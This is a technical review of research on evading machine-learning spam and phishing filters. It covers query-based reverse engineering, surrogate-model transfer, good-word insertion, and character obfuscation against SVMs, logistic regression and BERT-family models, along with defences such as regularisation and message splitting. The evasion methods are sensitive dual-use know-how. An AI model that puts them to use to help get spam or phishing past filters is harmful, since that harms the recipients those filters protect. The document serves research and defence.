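However, the experiment favoured the defender in two ways. Lowd and Meek chose the number of duplicates, from one to 100, based on performance on the test data, and they did not test an attacker who queries the retrained filter for a new list of words. They call the study preliminary and say they assume, and hope, that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

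### What carries over to a linear SVM

Both of Lowd and Meek's query attacks rely only on the filter's labels and on a score that is a sum of word weights, so they would work the same way against a linear SVM with binary features. With length normalisation, the comparisons between words become approximate. Lowd and Meek did not test an SVM, although they note its similarity to logistic regression.

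The word counts for logistic regression don't carry over to an SVM. An SVM's counts depend on its most negative weights and on how far its blocked spam is above the threshold, both of which vary with the training data and C. A wide L2 margin doesn't rule out a similar result, since the ordinary SVM objective doesn't directly limit the largest weight.

### How many queries a near-optimal evasion needs

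A word list serves a whole campaign. A spammer might instead want to get one particular message through with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, analyse this problem, which they call adversarial classifier reverse engineering. They make several assumptions:

- The attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can submit any combination of feature values.
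- The attacker starts with one message that the classifier labels spam and one that it labels legitimate.
- Each feature has a cost per unit of change, and the total cost of an edit is the sum of these costs.

The attacker succeeds by finding a message that passes with close to the smallest possible change, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the problem.

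If the features can take any real value, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. When all costs are equal, the lowest cost is the L1 distance to the boundary, |s|/‖w‖∞. The attacker first finds a point close to the boundary, much as in the word-list attacks, then changes one feature by a known amount and measures how far each other feature must move to bring the point back to the boundary. Features with larger weights need smaller changes. With enough queries, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as desired.

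A wide margin forces the attacker to make a larger edit but does little to slow the search for it. The attacker doubles a step until it crosses the decision boundary, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the crossing. Doubling the distance to the boundary therefore adds only about one query for the final feature.

Binary features make the attack harder because the attacker can't change a word's value by a fraction to measure its weight. Lowd and Meek prove that even determining whether any pair of messages could reveal the sign of a given word's weight is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses a classifier with whole-number weights, a whole-number threshold and one extra word with a tiny weight. The tiny weight can change a label only if some subset of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a subset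 is a well-known hard problem.

An attacker can get spam past the filter with few word changes, even without learning all the weights. Suppose every word change counts equally. The attacker starts from a message the filter labels legitimate and lists its differences from the desired spam. They then try to undo each difference, keeping the result if the filter still labels it legitimate. When no single difference can be undone, they try to replace any two with one new change, and repeat both steps until neither works.

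On the six-word filter, "meeting agenda" is five changes away from the desired message, "free winner click". Restoring "free" gives a score of −0.9, which still passes. Restoring "winner" as well would raise the score to 0.1, so the attacker leaves it out. Restoring "click" instead gives −0.1, which passes. Removing "meeting" or "agenda" would now make the message spam, so the attacker keeps both. The final message, "free click meeting agenda", is three changes away from the desired one, which is the minimum edit count.

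In general, this method never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. The main idea is clearest when the current changes and the best possible ones have no words in common:

1. Let S be the reduction in score that the spam needs, and suppose that the best solution achieves it with m changes. At least one of them must contribute S/m or more.
2. Suppose that the attacker is still using more than 2m changes. Leaving out any one of them would make the reduction too small, so the 2m or more that remain contribute less than S in total. Some pair of them therefore contributes less than S/m.
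3. Replacing that pair with the strong change from step 1 keeps the message legitimate and saves one change. The search therefore can't have finished.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this method on the Hotmail filters. The attacker could change only words from a chosen list, except during the initial search for a point near the boundary. They ran the method 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

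| Filter | Candidate words | Median changes | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Logistic regression | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most frequent words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 most frequent words | 12 | 10,000 |

The median result was within 17% of the minimum in every setting, and the worst was 50% above it. Shortening the list to 1,000 words cut the queries by more than 90% and required only two more changes against logistic regression. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of logistic regression runs in which the initial search failed, meaning that swapping words in the body never changed the label. An attacker could then start again from a different pair of messages.

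Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers whose spam or legitimate region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A linear boundary makes both regions convex. They also showed that the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary.

When the spam region is convex, their method uses the set of all points within an L1 distance r of the desired message. This set has two corners for each feature, one with the feature increased by r and one with it decreased by r. If the filter labels every corner spam, the whole set must be spam because the region is convex, so any evasion must cost more than r. If any corner passes, the attacker has found an evasion of cost r. The attacker gets close to the lowest cost by repeatedly narrowing the range of r.

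With D features and L rounds of narrowing, checking all corners in every round takes a number of queries proportional to L × D. Nelson and colleagues mixed a deep search along one feature with checks of the others, which reduced the number to the order of L + √L × D and improved on the earlier method for linear classifiers. They prove that any method needs at least D queries in the worst case for the wider class of classifiers with a convex spam region. They also show that the attacker can need exponentially many queries when the size of the changes is measured in the L2 norm.

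Their method assumes real-valued features, unrestricted queries and a classifier that stays fixed during the attack. The factor-of-two result is therefore more relevant to a filter that records only which words are present.

### Attacking a surrogate model

A spammer who can't query the filter can train a surrogate model on similar messages and hope that edits chosen against it also work on the target. The frequency-ratio list is a crude version of this attack, since it is roughly a naive Bayes model built from public text. The attack needed fewer words against the naive Bayes filter than against logistic regression with three of the four sources.

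For linear models, the similarity of the weights determines how well the edits transfer. Let w be the target's weights and v the surrogate's. If the attacker makes the most effective change of L2 length ε against the surrogate, the target's score falls by

ε × (w·v)/‖v‖₂ = ε‖w‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. With full knowledge, the attacker could lower it by ε‖w‖₂. If the cosine is 0.5, the attack is half as effective and the attacker needs a change twice as long.

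A surrogate can agree well with the target model overall and still disagree about which words are strongest. This matters because word edits depend on the few words at the top of the surrogate's ranking. If a surrogate for the six-word filter wrongly ranked "thanks" as the strongest good word, inserting it would lower the real score by only 0.4, while inserting "meeting" would lower it by 0.9.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive the cosine formula for general models and identify two other influences on transfer. The first is the target's sensitivity to input changes, which for a linear score is the dual norm of its weights. The second is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample. A surrogate whose loss varies a lot may reflect quirks of its training set that the target doesn't share.

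They tested these ideas on images of handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. In each case they trained weakly and strongly regularised versions of several types of classifier. For the linear SVM, they set C to 100 for weak regularisation and 0.01 for strong. The attacker knew the features but did not have the target's training data and could not query the target.

The malware experiment is the closer match to text. Its 5,000 binary features recorded properties of an app, and the attacker could add up to 30 of them but remove none, much like a spammer who only inserts words. Two results held for the linear SVM in both experiments, with differences that were statistically significant:

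- The strongly regularised SVM was harder to evade for an attacker with full knowledge.
- The strongly regularised SVM was also the better surrogate, because attacks designed against it succeeded more often against other models.

In the digit experiment, the strongly regularised surrogates worked about as well when the attacker trained them on only 20% of the surrogate data, so an attacker may need only a modest sample of similar data. Demontis and colleagues also recommend making more changes than are needed to cross the surrogate's boundary, because an example that barely crosses it may not cross the target's.

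Strong regularisation should make an attacker's surrogate model rely less on words that look important only because of chance patterns in its training set. The words it ranks highest are then more likely to separate spam from legitimate mail in other training sets too. An attacker who can query the target can also find words that have large weights only in that model, which a surrogate trained on other messages would probably miss. Keeping the training messages secret may therefore protect the target's accidental weak points, but not its reliance on words that are strong evidence in most mail.

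Demontis and colleagues advise defenders to prefer strongly regularised models as long as these still perform well on ordinary data. They limit this comparison to models trained with the same algorithm because weight sizes can't be compared directly across algorithms. Their results therefore support lowering C in an SVM that must withstand evasion, but don't establish whether an SVM is safer than logistic regression or naive Bayes.

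## How many word changes evade a linear SVM in experiments

Lowd and Meek counted the words needed to evade naive Bayes and logistic regression, but not an SVM. Other researchers have attacked SVMs, using malicious PDF files and spam from public collections. Their edit counts range from about five to 500, largely because the attackers knew different things and followed different rules.

### The SVM and logistic regression on TREC 2007

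In their 2014 security evaluation, Biggio and colleagues considered a designer choosing between a linear SVM and logistic regression for a spam filter. They used the first 20,000 emails of the TREC 2007 collection in order of arrival, training on the first 10,000 and testing on the rest. Binary features recorded which words occurred in each email. They trained each classifier separately with the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 most informative words, giving eight filters to compare.

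Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew every weight and could insert or obfuscate any word, up to a fixed number of changes per email. They applied the attack to all the spam in the test set and none of the legitimate mail, editing the feature vectors rather than the emails.

A filter's score is the area under the curve that plots its detection rate against the share of legitimate mail it blocks, for shares from 0 to 10%. A perfect filter scores 0.1. Multiplying the score by ten gives the average detection rate over that range, so a filter that scores 0.05 catches half the spam on average.

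All eight filters did about equally well on unmodified mail. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates and reached zero after 30 to 50 word changes, depending on the filter. A score of zero means that the filter catches no spam unless it blocks more than 10% of legitimate mail. Only the spam that was hardest to disguise therefore needed 30 to 50 changes, and most messages would have needed fewer. Fifty words are 5% of the smallest vocabulary and 0.25% of the largest.

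Logistic regression with 20,000 words did better than the other seven filters, including all four SVMs, at every number of changes, without losing ordinary accuracy. It also beat the other three logistic regression filters, so the result doesn't show that logistic regression was more robust than the SVM at every vocabulary size.

### Why the margin may not have helped

Biggio and colleagues don't explain why the best logistic regression filter did better. Neither the L2 margin nor logistic regression directly limits the largest weights, so the difference must come from how each method distributes its weights.

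One possible cause is the loss function. Correctly classified messages outside the margin don't affect an SVM's weights, but every message affects the weights in logistic regression. A message's effect on the weights of its words is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. A spam message that scores 3 has p ≈ 0.953, so 1 − p is about 0.047. Together, 2,000 such messages have about as much effect as 95 that the model gets completely wrong.

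Easy spam can therefore keep raising the weights of words that the filter doesn't strictly need. If more words contribute to a typical spam message's score, an attacker has to cancel more of them. This would also fit the strong result with 20,000 words, since a larger vocabulary contains more redundant evidence.

The training procedures differed too. Biggio and colleagues chose the SVM's C by cross-validation on unmodified mail. They trained logistic regression by online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each message, so the size and number of steps also limit how large the weights can grow. Either the loss or the limits on the weights could therefore explain the gap. Logistic regression does not always produce even weights. In the Hotmail experiment, its strongest good words had much larger weights than those of naive Bayes.

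### Adding good words to TREC 2006 spam

In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) tested an attacker who didn't know the weights. They sorted 36,674 emails from the TREC 2006 collection by date and divided them into 11 groups of about 3,300. They trained on each group and tested on the next, then averaged the ten results. The features were TF-IDF values for the 500 most informative words. The paper doesn't state the SVM's kernel, but Weka, the software they used, uses a linear SVM by default.

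The researchers ranked all the words in the collection by how much more frequent they were in legitimate mail than in spam, and kept the top 1,000 as good words. They then appended up to 500 words, drawn at random from this list, to half the spam messages in each test set. Only about 10% of the added words were among the filter's 500 features, so adding 500 words changed roughly 50 entries in the vector. The other added words had no effect, and they could not dilute the message because the researchers scaled each word's count by its highest value in any email rather than by message length.

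For the detection rates below, they set each threshold so that 90% of the blocked emails were spam.

| Filter | Spam caught without an attack | Spam caught with 500 words added to half of it | Chance that an attacked spam message outscores a legitimate email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 42% |
| SVM | 98.4% | 53.1% | 35% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 25% |

Half the spam was unmodified, so a filter could catch about 49% of the total without stopping any of the attacked messages. The SVM caught 53.1%, only slightly more.

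The last column doesn't depend on the threshold. It is based on the area under the full detection curve, which equals the chance that a random spam message scores higher than a random legitimate one. For the SVM, this area was 0.979 without an attack and 0.664 with 500 added words. The second figure is the average for the modified and unmodified halves, so the area for the modified half must have been about 0.35. This means the SVM usually gave an attacked spam message a lower spam score than a legitimate email.

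Smaller attacks did much less damage. The same calculation gives 84% for the SVM after 50 added words and 73% after 100. Logistic regression and the SVM had almost the same accuracy on unmodified mail, but logistic regression was slightly ahead at every attack strength. The same was true of the best filter and the SVM on TREC 2007.

In a second test, Jorgensen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training set and the 500 selected features. They added every good word among those features to every spam message, which defeated all three filters. The SVM caught 3.4% of the spam, logistic regression 5.7%, and naive Bayes 5.5%. The attack didn't require the weights because it used all the good words.

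Retraining the SVM with ten good words added to half of the training spam raised its detection rate under the 500-word attack by 29%, to about 69%. With 30 or more added, good words in the test spam began to make detection more likely. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that these results depend on the attacker drawing good words from the same list used for the training messages.

They also describe a larger experiment by Webb and colleagues (2005), who used about a million emails and four filters, one of them an SVM. Webb and colleagues combined spam with parts of legitimate emails, using up to twice as much legitimate text as spam. The filters' accuracy fell from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75%.

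### Splitting a message so that good words cannot cancel bad ones

Jorgensen and colleagues proposed an alternative based on multiple-instance learning, in which the classifier treats a message as a set of parts and labels it spam if at least one part is spam. They used a version of logistic regression that scores each part separately. The probability that the message is legitimate is the product of the probabilities that each part is legitimate.

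The six-word filter can illustrate the effect if its score is the log odds of spam and its features are word counts. The message "free winner click" with "meeting" added three times normally scores 3.0 − 2.7 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it passes. If the spam words and good words are scored as separate parts, the spam part scores 2.5 and has an 8% chance of being legitimate, while the good part scores −3.2 and has a 96% chance. The chance that the whole message is legitimate is the product, about 7%, so the filter blocks it. Adding more good words can improve only the good part, so the product can never exceed 8%.

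They tried four ways of splitting a message:

- *By position* puts the top half of the email in one part and the bottom half in the other.
- *By word type* sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, according to how often each word occurs in the two classes.
- *By projection* compares the message's vector with a typical spam vector and a typical legitimate one, and keeps the component along each.
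- *By subtraction* subtracts the average spam vector to make one part and the average legitimate vector to make the other.

| Split | Spam caught without an attack | Spam caught with 500 words added to half of it |
|---|---|---|
| By word type | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| By position | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| By projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| By subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |

Only the split by word type resisted the attack well. Splitting by position works if the sender puts all the good words at one end and the block is short enough that some spam words fall in a part without good words. Jorgensen and colleagues defeated it by spreading the good words through the message, with three before and after every six original words, which reduced detection to 50.6%.

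Legitimate-looking words still help the filter detect spam. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded everything except the spam-like part, the good-word attack had no effect, but the filter caught at most 75.7% of spam. Ordinary logistic regression trained only on spam-like words was also immune to the attack and caught at most 72.3%. The split by word type kept most of the benefit of the legitimate-looking words, although it caught slightly less unmodified spam than the ordinary filters.

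Jorgensen and colleagues tested only word insertion. They left out obfuscation, such as misspelling "free", and suggested that a separate program could reverse it before filtering. Such a misspelling would directly lower the score of the spam-like part, and the split offers no protection against that. Even with insertion alone, an attacker who knew the selected features reduced the best version's detection rate to 74.3%, and only 77.2% of the emails that version blocked were spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter in that test defeated for practical purposes.

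### Malicious PDFs described by keyword counts

The features in the PDF experiment of *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* resemble a bag of words with counts. They recorded how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. One keyword was /OpenAction, which marks an action that runs when someone opens the file. Unlike an attacker who edits prose, one who edits a malicious PDF doesn't have to keep any sentences readable.

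The researchers split 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs at random into equal training and test sets, repeated this five times and averaged the results. They capped each keyword count at 100 and set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none, because removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file. The researchers computed the attack on the keyword counts and argued that building a matching PDF would be straightforward.

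An attacker with full knowledge of the linear SVM could disguise almost every malicious file with 5 to 10 keyword additions, whatever the value of C. The attacker usually kept adding the keyword /Linearized. An attacker without the weights did almost as well by training a surrogate on 100 files that the target had labelled. Biggio, Corona and colleagues report the same figures in their later chapter on SVM security, but they reused the set-up, so this isn't independent confirmation.

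The researchers also tested an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It bases its score on a file's similarity to individual training files, where the similarity to training file xᵢ is

exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²),

and γ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The effect of adding a keyword therefore changes as the file changes, and a keyword that helps at first may stop helping. The RBF SVM was harder to evade than the linear one.

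A small neural network with one hidden layer appeared much more robust than either SVM, but this may be because the attack followed the slope of the score, and the network's score was nearly flat for most malicious files. With no clear direction, the attack often stopped after a few steps, even though a successful change might have existed.

A second version of the attack added a term that drew each file towards known harmless ones. It worked much better against the network and better against the RBF SVM, but it was slower to evade the linear SVM because the original attack already took the most direct route. The network's apparent advantage was therefore at least partly due to a weakness in the original attack.

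### Marginal and gradient-based attacks

In a later spam study, *Marginal Attacks of Generating Adversarial Examples for Spam Filtering* (2021), Gu, Xie and colleagues attacked a naive Bayes filter by adding sensitive words to messages. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* reports that they proposed three strategies for selecting the words and that adding even one word significantly reduced the filter's accuracy. The same messages also disrupted a linear SVM, logistic regression and a decision tree, so words chosen against naive Bayes can transfer to an SVM.

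Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Email Content against Machine Learning Based Spam Email Detection*, used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that harms the classifier most and brings the total change back within a limit whenever it exceeds it. For a linear score, this direction depends only on the weights, so it is the same at every step. Against a linear SVM with an L2 limit, the attack therefore produces a change that could be calculated from the weights in a single step.

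Turning the result into text is difficult because a sender can't add a fraction of a word. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, note that features without a continuous scale severely limit gradient-based attacks. According to the spam-filter review, Wang and colleagues tried two solutions. One approximates the TF-IDF values the attack calls for, and the other inserts special words into the original email. They tested both on an SVM and three other kinds of classifier, with and without knowledge of the target.

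The same review describes a related attack by Cheng and colleagues that significantly reduced the accuracy of spam detectors that included an SVM. They compared TF-IDF with Word2vec and Doc2vec, two methods that represent text as dense lists of learned numbers.

The review also covers a study by Ozkan and colleagues of naive Bayes and SVM filters. Adding or substituting words greatly reduced accuracy, while obfuscating words or changing how they were divided had limited effect, probably because a sender can obfuscate only the spam words already in a message but can choose good words from the whole vocabulary. These accounts of the later attacks report falls in accuracy, not the minimum number of word changes needed to evade an SVM, so they can't be ranked against the earlier experiments on that measure.

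### Comparing the edit counts

| Experiment | What the researchers edited | What the attacker knew | Result for the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2007 spam | Binary feature vectors | All the weights | No spam caught after 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter |
| TREC 2006 spam, random good words | Messages | Word frequencies in the collection | 53.1% caught after 500 words were added to half the spam |
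| TREC 2006 spam, full word list | Messages | Training set and selected features | 3.4% caught |
| Malicious PDFs | Keyword counts | All the weights | Almost every file missed after 5 to 10 additions |

About 50 of the 500 words added in the TREC 2006 experiment affected the filter, so the effective number of changes was close to that on TREC 2007. The TREC 2007 attacker did more damage with those changes by choosing the most useful words and obfuscating spam words. However, a spammer who doesn't know which words are features still has to add all 500, and the recipient may notice.

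The PDF count is lower partly because the attacker could use the best keyword repeatedly. On TREC 2007, each word could change the score only once, so the attacker had to move on to words with smaller weights. The stopping points also differ. The TREC 2007 count is how many changes it took to reduce detection to zero, even with 10% of legitimate mail blocked. The PDF count is how many it took for almost every malicious file to pass a filter that flagged 0.5% of harmless files. The two counts therefore don't show that text SVMs are several times harder to evade than PDF SVMs.

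Because the TREC 2007 attacker didn't have to produce readable emails, that result is best read as a worst case for the filter. The TREC 2006 messages kept all their original text but ended in a block of unrelated words.

### Why C mattered in some experiments and not in others

C made little difference in the PDF experiment, but tighter regularisation increased the number of words needed to evade Lowd and Meek's logistic regression filter by 60% to 100%. A low C also made the linear SVM harder to evade in the Android transfer experiment.

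The effect of C on the number of changes needed for evasion depends on how it changes the largest usable weights relative to the score of a typical malicious example. Shrinking every weight and the constant by the same factor leaves the number unchanged, as it would have for the Hotmail filter. If a file scores 3 and the best keyword has a weight of −0.5, six additions bring the score to zero. Halving the keyword's weight raises the number to 12 only if the file's score stays at 3.

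C may also have no effect on the weights. When the training data are separable and C is high enough, the soft-margin SVM gives the same solution as the hard-margin one. In the hard-margin solution with margin δ, the coefficients αᵢ in the formula for the weights add up to 1/δ², and each class accounts for half of the total. No coefficient can therefore exceed 1/(2δ²), so every C above that value gives the same classifier.

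This limit depends heavily on the scale of the features. The PDF counts could be as high as 100, which leaves room for wide margins. With a margin of 2, every C above 0.125 gives the same SVM. In Joachims's "corn" category, the limit is about 190 if the longest document vector has length one, so a much wider range of C could affect the weights. The PDF classifiers labelled almost all the unmodified test files correctly, which suggests that the classes were close to separable, but the paper doesn't report the margins, so this is only a possible explanation. The Hotmail data contained mislabelled messages and its classes probably overlapped, which would make the penalty matter more.

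The number of features and the edit rules both limited how much the SVM in the PDF experiment could gain from evening out its weights. It had only about 100 keywords to spread weight across, while the Hotmail filter had roughly 290,000 features. The PDF attacker could also repeat one keyword, so evening out the second, third and fourth largest weights would have done little to slow the attack. With binary features, repeating a word has no effect, so those weights matter as soon as the attacker needs more than one word.

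The PDF result is too coarse to rule out a modest benefit. The reported range is 5 to 10 additions, so the number an attacker needs could double, matching the largest gain in the Hotmail experiment, and still fall within that range.

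## How linear and neural text classifiers compare under the same attacks

In the PDF experiment, a neural network looked harder to evade than either SVM, partly because the first attack on it was weak. Later studies of SMS spam and phishing email tested neural networks and simpler word-based classifiers against the same attacks. The networks usually do better on unmodified messages, but the evidence on whether they are harder to fool is mixed.

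A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, so the effect of a word can depend on the words around it. Several of the networks below are versions of BERT, which developers train first on large amounts of general text and then on labelled messages. DistilBERT is a smaller version.

### SMS spam with altered keywords

Salman and colleagues set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages from a collection of 67,010 SMS messages for testing, and trained seven classifiers on the rest. In the test, BERT missed 1.1% of the spam and an SVM missed 9.5%. Each flagged about 0.3% of the legitimate messages as spam.

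The researchers then altered a sample of the test spam. Five of their attacks visibly changed single characters or spacing in frequent spam keywords, and a sixth visible attack replaced keywords with related words. Two others used invisible characters and look-alike letters. The table shows the share of spam that five of the classifiers detected. For the six visible attacks, it gives the lowest and highest figures.

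| Classifier | Unaltered | Visible edits | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 76.8% | 10.5–18.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 70.7–76.3% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Convolutional network | 85.5% | 35.9–42.6% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| LSTM network | 93.9% | 49.7–76.8% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 94.1–97.2% | 94.9% | 41.3% |

The SVM detected less than 20% of the spam under every attack. BERT detected at least 94% except when the attack used look-alike letters, which reduced its detection rate to 41.3%.

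Much of this gap probably comes from the features. The SVM had one feature per whole word, and its preprocessing kept only alphabetic words, so it dropped most altered keywords. Its detection rate was the same for invisible characters and look-alike letters, as expected if both edits removed the same words. BERT's tokeniser, the program that divides text into units, splits an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces, some of which may still be informative. It also deletes many zero-width characters, which probably explains why they did so little damage. The tokeniser of RoBERTa, a related model, keeps them. A RoBERTa spam filter that the researchers downloaded detected 99.7% of the unaltered spam but only 17.6% of the spam with invisible characters.

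The fastText result also counts against a simple division between linear and neural models. In its standard form, fastText averages the learned vectors of a message's features and applies a linear rule to the average, so each feature adds a fixed amount to the score before division by the number of features. This linear classifier caught far more visibly altered spam than the convolutional network, which detects patterns in short stretches of text. On most of the visible attacks, it also did about as well as the LSTM, a network that processes words in order.

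Salman and colleagues say they attacked a sample of 300 messages, but their published percentages can't come from 300 messages and do fit a sample of 392. They also say they drew the sample at random from the test spam, yet the SVM detected 90.5% of all the test spam and only 76.8% of the unaltered sample, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The sample was unusually hard for the SVM even before the attack, but this doesn't explain why the SVM's detection rate then fell from 76.8% to below 20%.

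The researchers also don't report how many keywords they altered per message, so the results can't be converted into minimum edit counts. They don't make clear whether they tailored the edits to each classifier, and they apparently didn't for at least one downloaded model, a very small version of BERT. That model detected 78.3% of the unaltered spam and 89.0% after the researchers inserted characters. An attacker who tested edits on it would have kept the original wording whenever an edit made detection more likely.

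### How close that SVM was to a linear one

The SVM in the SMS study took TF-IDF features as input and used the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which are C = 1 and an RBF kernel. The RBF kernel makes it nonlinear, but with these settings it behaves much like a linear SVM for most messages.

By default, scikit-learn scales each TF-IDF vector to length one. The squared distance between a message x and training message xᵢ is then 2 − 2cᵢ, where cᵢ = x·xᵢ measures their overlap and ranges from 0 to 1. The library sets γ to 1 divided by the product of the number of features and the variance of their values. With n features and vectors of length one, this variance is close to 1/n, so γ is close to 1. The score is therefore approximately

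b + Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(2cᵢ − 2) = b + e⁻² Σ αᵢyᵢ (1 + 2cᵢ + 2cᵢ² + …).

SVM training balances the coefficients of the two classes, so Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and the constant term inside the brackets drops out. The next term gives 2e⁻² Σ αᵢyᵢcᵢ, which has the same form as the score of a linear SVM with weight vector w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ.

The remaining terms matter mainly when a message closely resembles a training message. The constant and linear terms add up to 1.4 at an overlap of 0.2, where the exact value is 1.49, but only to 2.6 at an overlap of 0.8, where the exact value is 4.95. An edited message usually overlaps less with the training spam than the original did, so the linear approximation is usually more accurate for the edited message.

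If an attack removes every known word, the message's vector is zero and its distance from every training message is 1. All the similarities are then equal, so their contributions cancel and the score is b, as it would be for a linear SVM. A linear SVM trained on the same features would probably have failed in much the same way, but Salman and colleagues did not test one.

### Phishing emails from another dataset

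Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, compared a linear classifier, logistic regression on TF-IDF features, with DistilBERT. They combined six public collections into 82,255 emails and held back a fifth for testing. Logistic regression used up to 20,000 words and bigrams. They trained DistilBERT on 50,000 of the 65,804 training emails because of hardware limits.

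The attacked emails come from a set that Gholampour and Verma published in 2023. It contains 163 phishing and 112 legitimate emails, produced with four automatic methods that replace words or alter characters.

| Test | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test emails, accuracy | 98.59% | 99.04% |
| Attacked emails, accuracy | 64.00% | 63.64% |
| Attacked emails, phishing detected | 87.12% | 90.80% |
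| Attacked emails, legitimate mail passed | 30.36% | 24.11% |

Both classifiers lost about 35 percentage points of accuracy, mostly because they flagged legitimate emails as phishing. Of logistic regression's 99 errors, 78 were on legitimate emails, as were 85 of DistilBERT's 100. Labelling every email as phishing would have given 59.3% accuracy on this set, only a few points below either classifier.

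Only missed phishing emails count as successful evasions, because a phisher gains nothing when a filter blocks somebody else's legitimate email. Logistic regression missed 21 phishing emails and DistilBERT missed 15, but DistilBERT also flagged seven more legitimate emails. A lower threshold would also catch slightly more phishing and flag slightly more legitimate email, so the difference doesn't show that DistilBERT separated the two classes better.

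The design also doesn't separate the effect of the attack from that of a new source of email, because Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not report results for the same 275 emails before alteration. Both classifiers might have flagged many of the legitimate ones anyway, because the training data contained few emails like them. This is more plausible given a second test, in which logistic regression caught 85.0% and DistilBERT 89.0% of 5,000 programmatically generated phishing emails that nobody had altered to evade detection. Both rates are slightly lower than those on the attacked phishing emails, so a change of source alone can lower detection by as much as the supposed attack did.

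Logistic regression and DistilBERT classified the same emails. Both were right on 151 and both were wrong on 75, while only logistic regression was wrong on 24 and only DistilBERT was wrong on 25. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from the 49 emails that just one classifier got wrong. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about five percentage points, so the study can't rule out a modest advantage for either classifier.

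Ahmed and Pourmoafi estimated how much each word contributed to the two classifiers' decisions on the attacked emails, and found no overlap between the models' highest-ranked features. For logistic regression, these included "click", "account" and "http". For DistilBERT, importance was spread over names and words whose contribution depended on context. Using context did not prevent DistilBERT from failing in a similar way, whether because of the attack or because the emails were unfamiliar.

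### Attacks on neural spam filters

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* reports tests of six neural networks trained on several email collections, but no linear classifiers. On the Enron collection of about 34,000 emails, all six were at least 97% accurate before any attack. The researchers then replaced influential words with a marker for an unknown word.

They tried three ways of selecting the words:

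- *Spam weights* come from giving an LSTM each word on its own and recording the spam probability.
- *Attention weights* measure how much emphasis an attention layer, a component that weighs the parts of a text, places on each word.
- *Replace-one scores* measure how far the LSTM's output moves when the unknown-word marker replaces one word in a message.

The table gives each network's accuracy after the attack.

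| Network | No attack | Spam weights | Attention weights | Replace-one scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Dense | 98.4% | 81.1% | 84.2% | 74.9% |
| Convolutional | 98.9% | 88.8% | 91.3% | 81.2% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 90.2% | 90.4% |

No network was the most robust against all three attacks. The convolutional network did best when the attacker used spam weights but had the second-lowest accuracy when the attacker used replace-one scores. DistilBERT was about 90% accurate against two of the attacks and 55% accurate against the other. A study with only one selection method could have ranked the networks very differently.

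These figures show that neural filters can lose most of their advantage over guessing, since always choosing the larger class would have been about 52% accurate. They don't give the share of spam that got through, because the researchers altered legitimate emails as well as spam, and the published tables and explanations are inconsistent about which class the errors came from.

Misspellings also reduced DistilBERT's accuracy, which fell to 63.7% when the attacker inserted characters into words chosen by spam weight. The BERT model in the SMS study still detected 96.9% of spam after character insertion. The size of the edits helps explain the difference. Salman and colleagues allowed one changed character per keyword, whereas the attack on DistilBERT inserted characters equal to about 30% of the word's length and could turn "localhost" into "loscahblhost".

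### Fixed and context-dependent word effects

For a linear filter with binary features, spam weights and replace-one scores would rank the words in the same order. A word on its own scores wᵢ + b, where b is the same for every word, and replacing it in a message lowers the score by wᵢ if the unknown-word marker has no weight. For a neural network, the two rankings can differ, because a word that looks harmless alone may be strong evidence of spam beside another word.

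A small artificial network shows how this affects the minimum edit count. With binary features, let the score be

3 × max(0, free + winner − 1) − 0.5.

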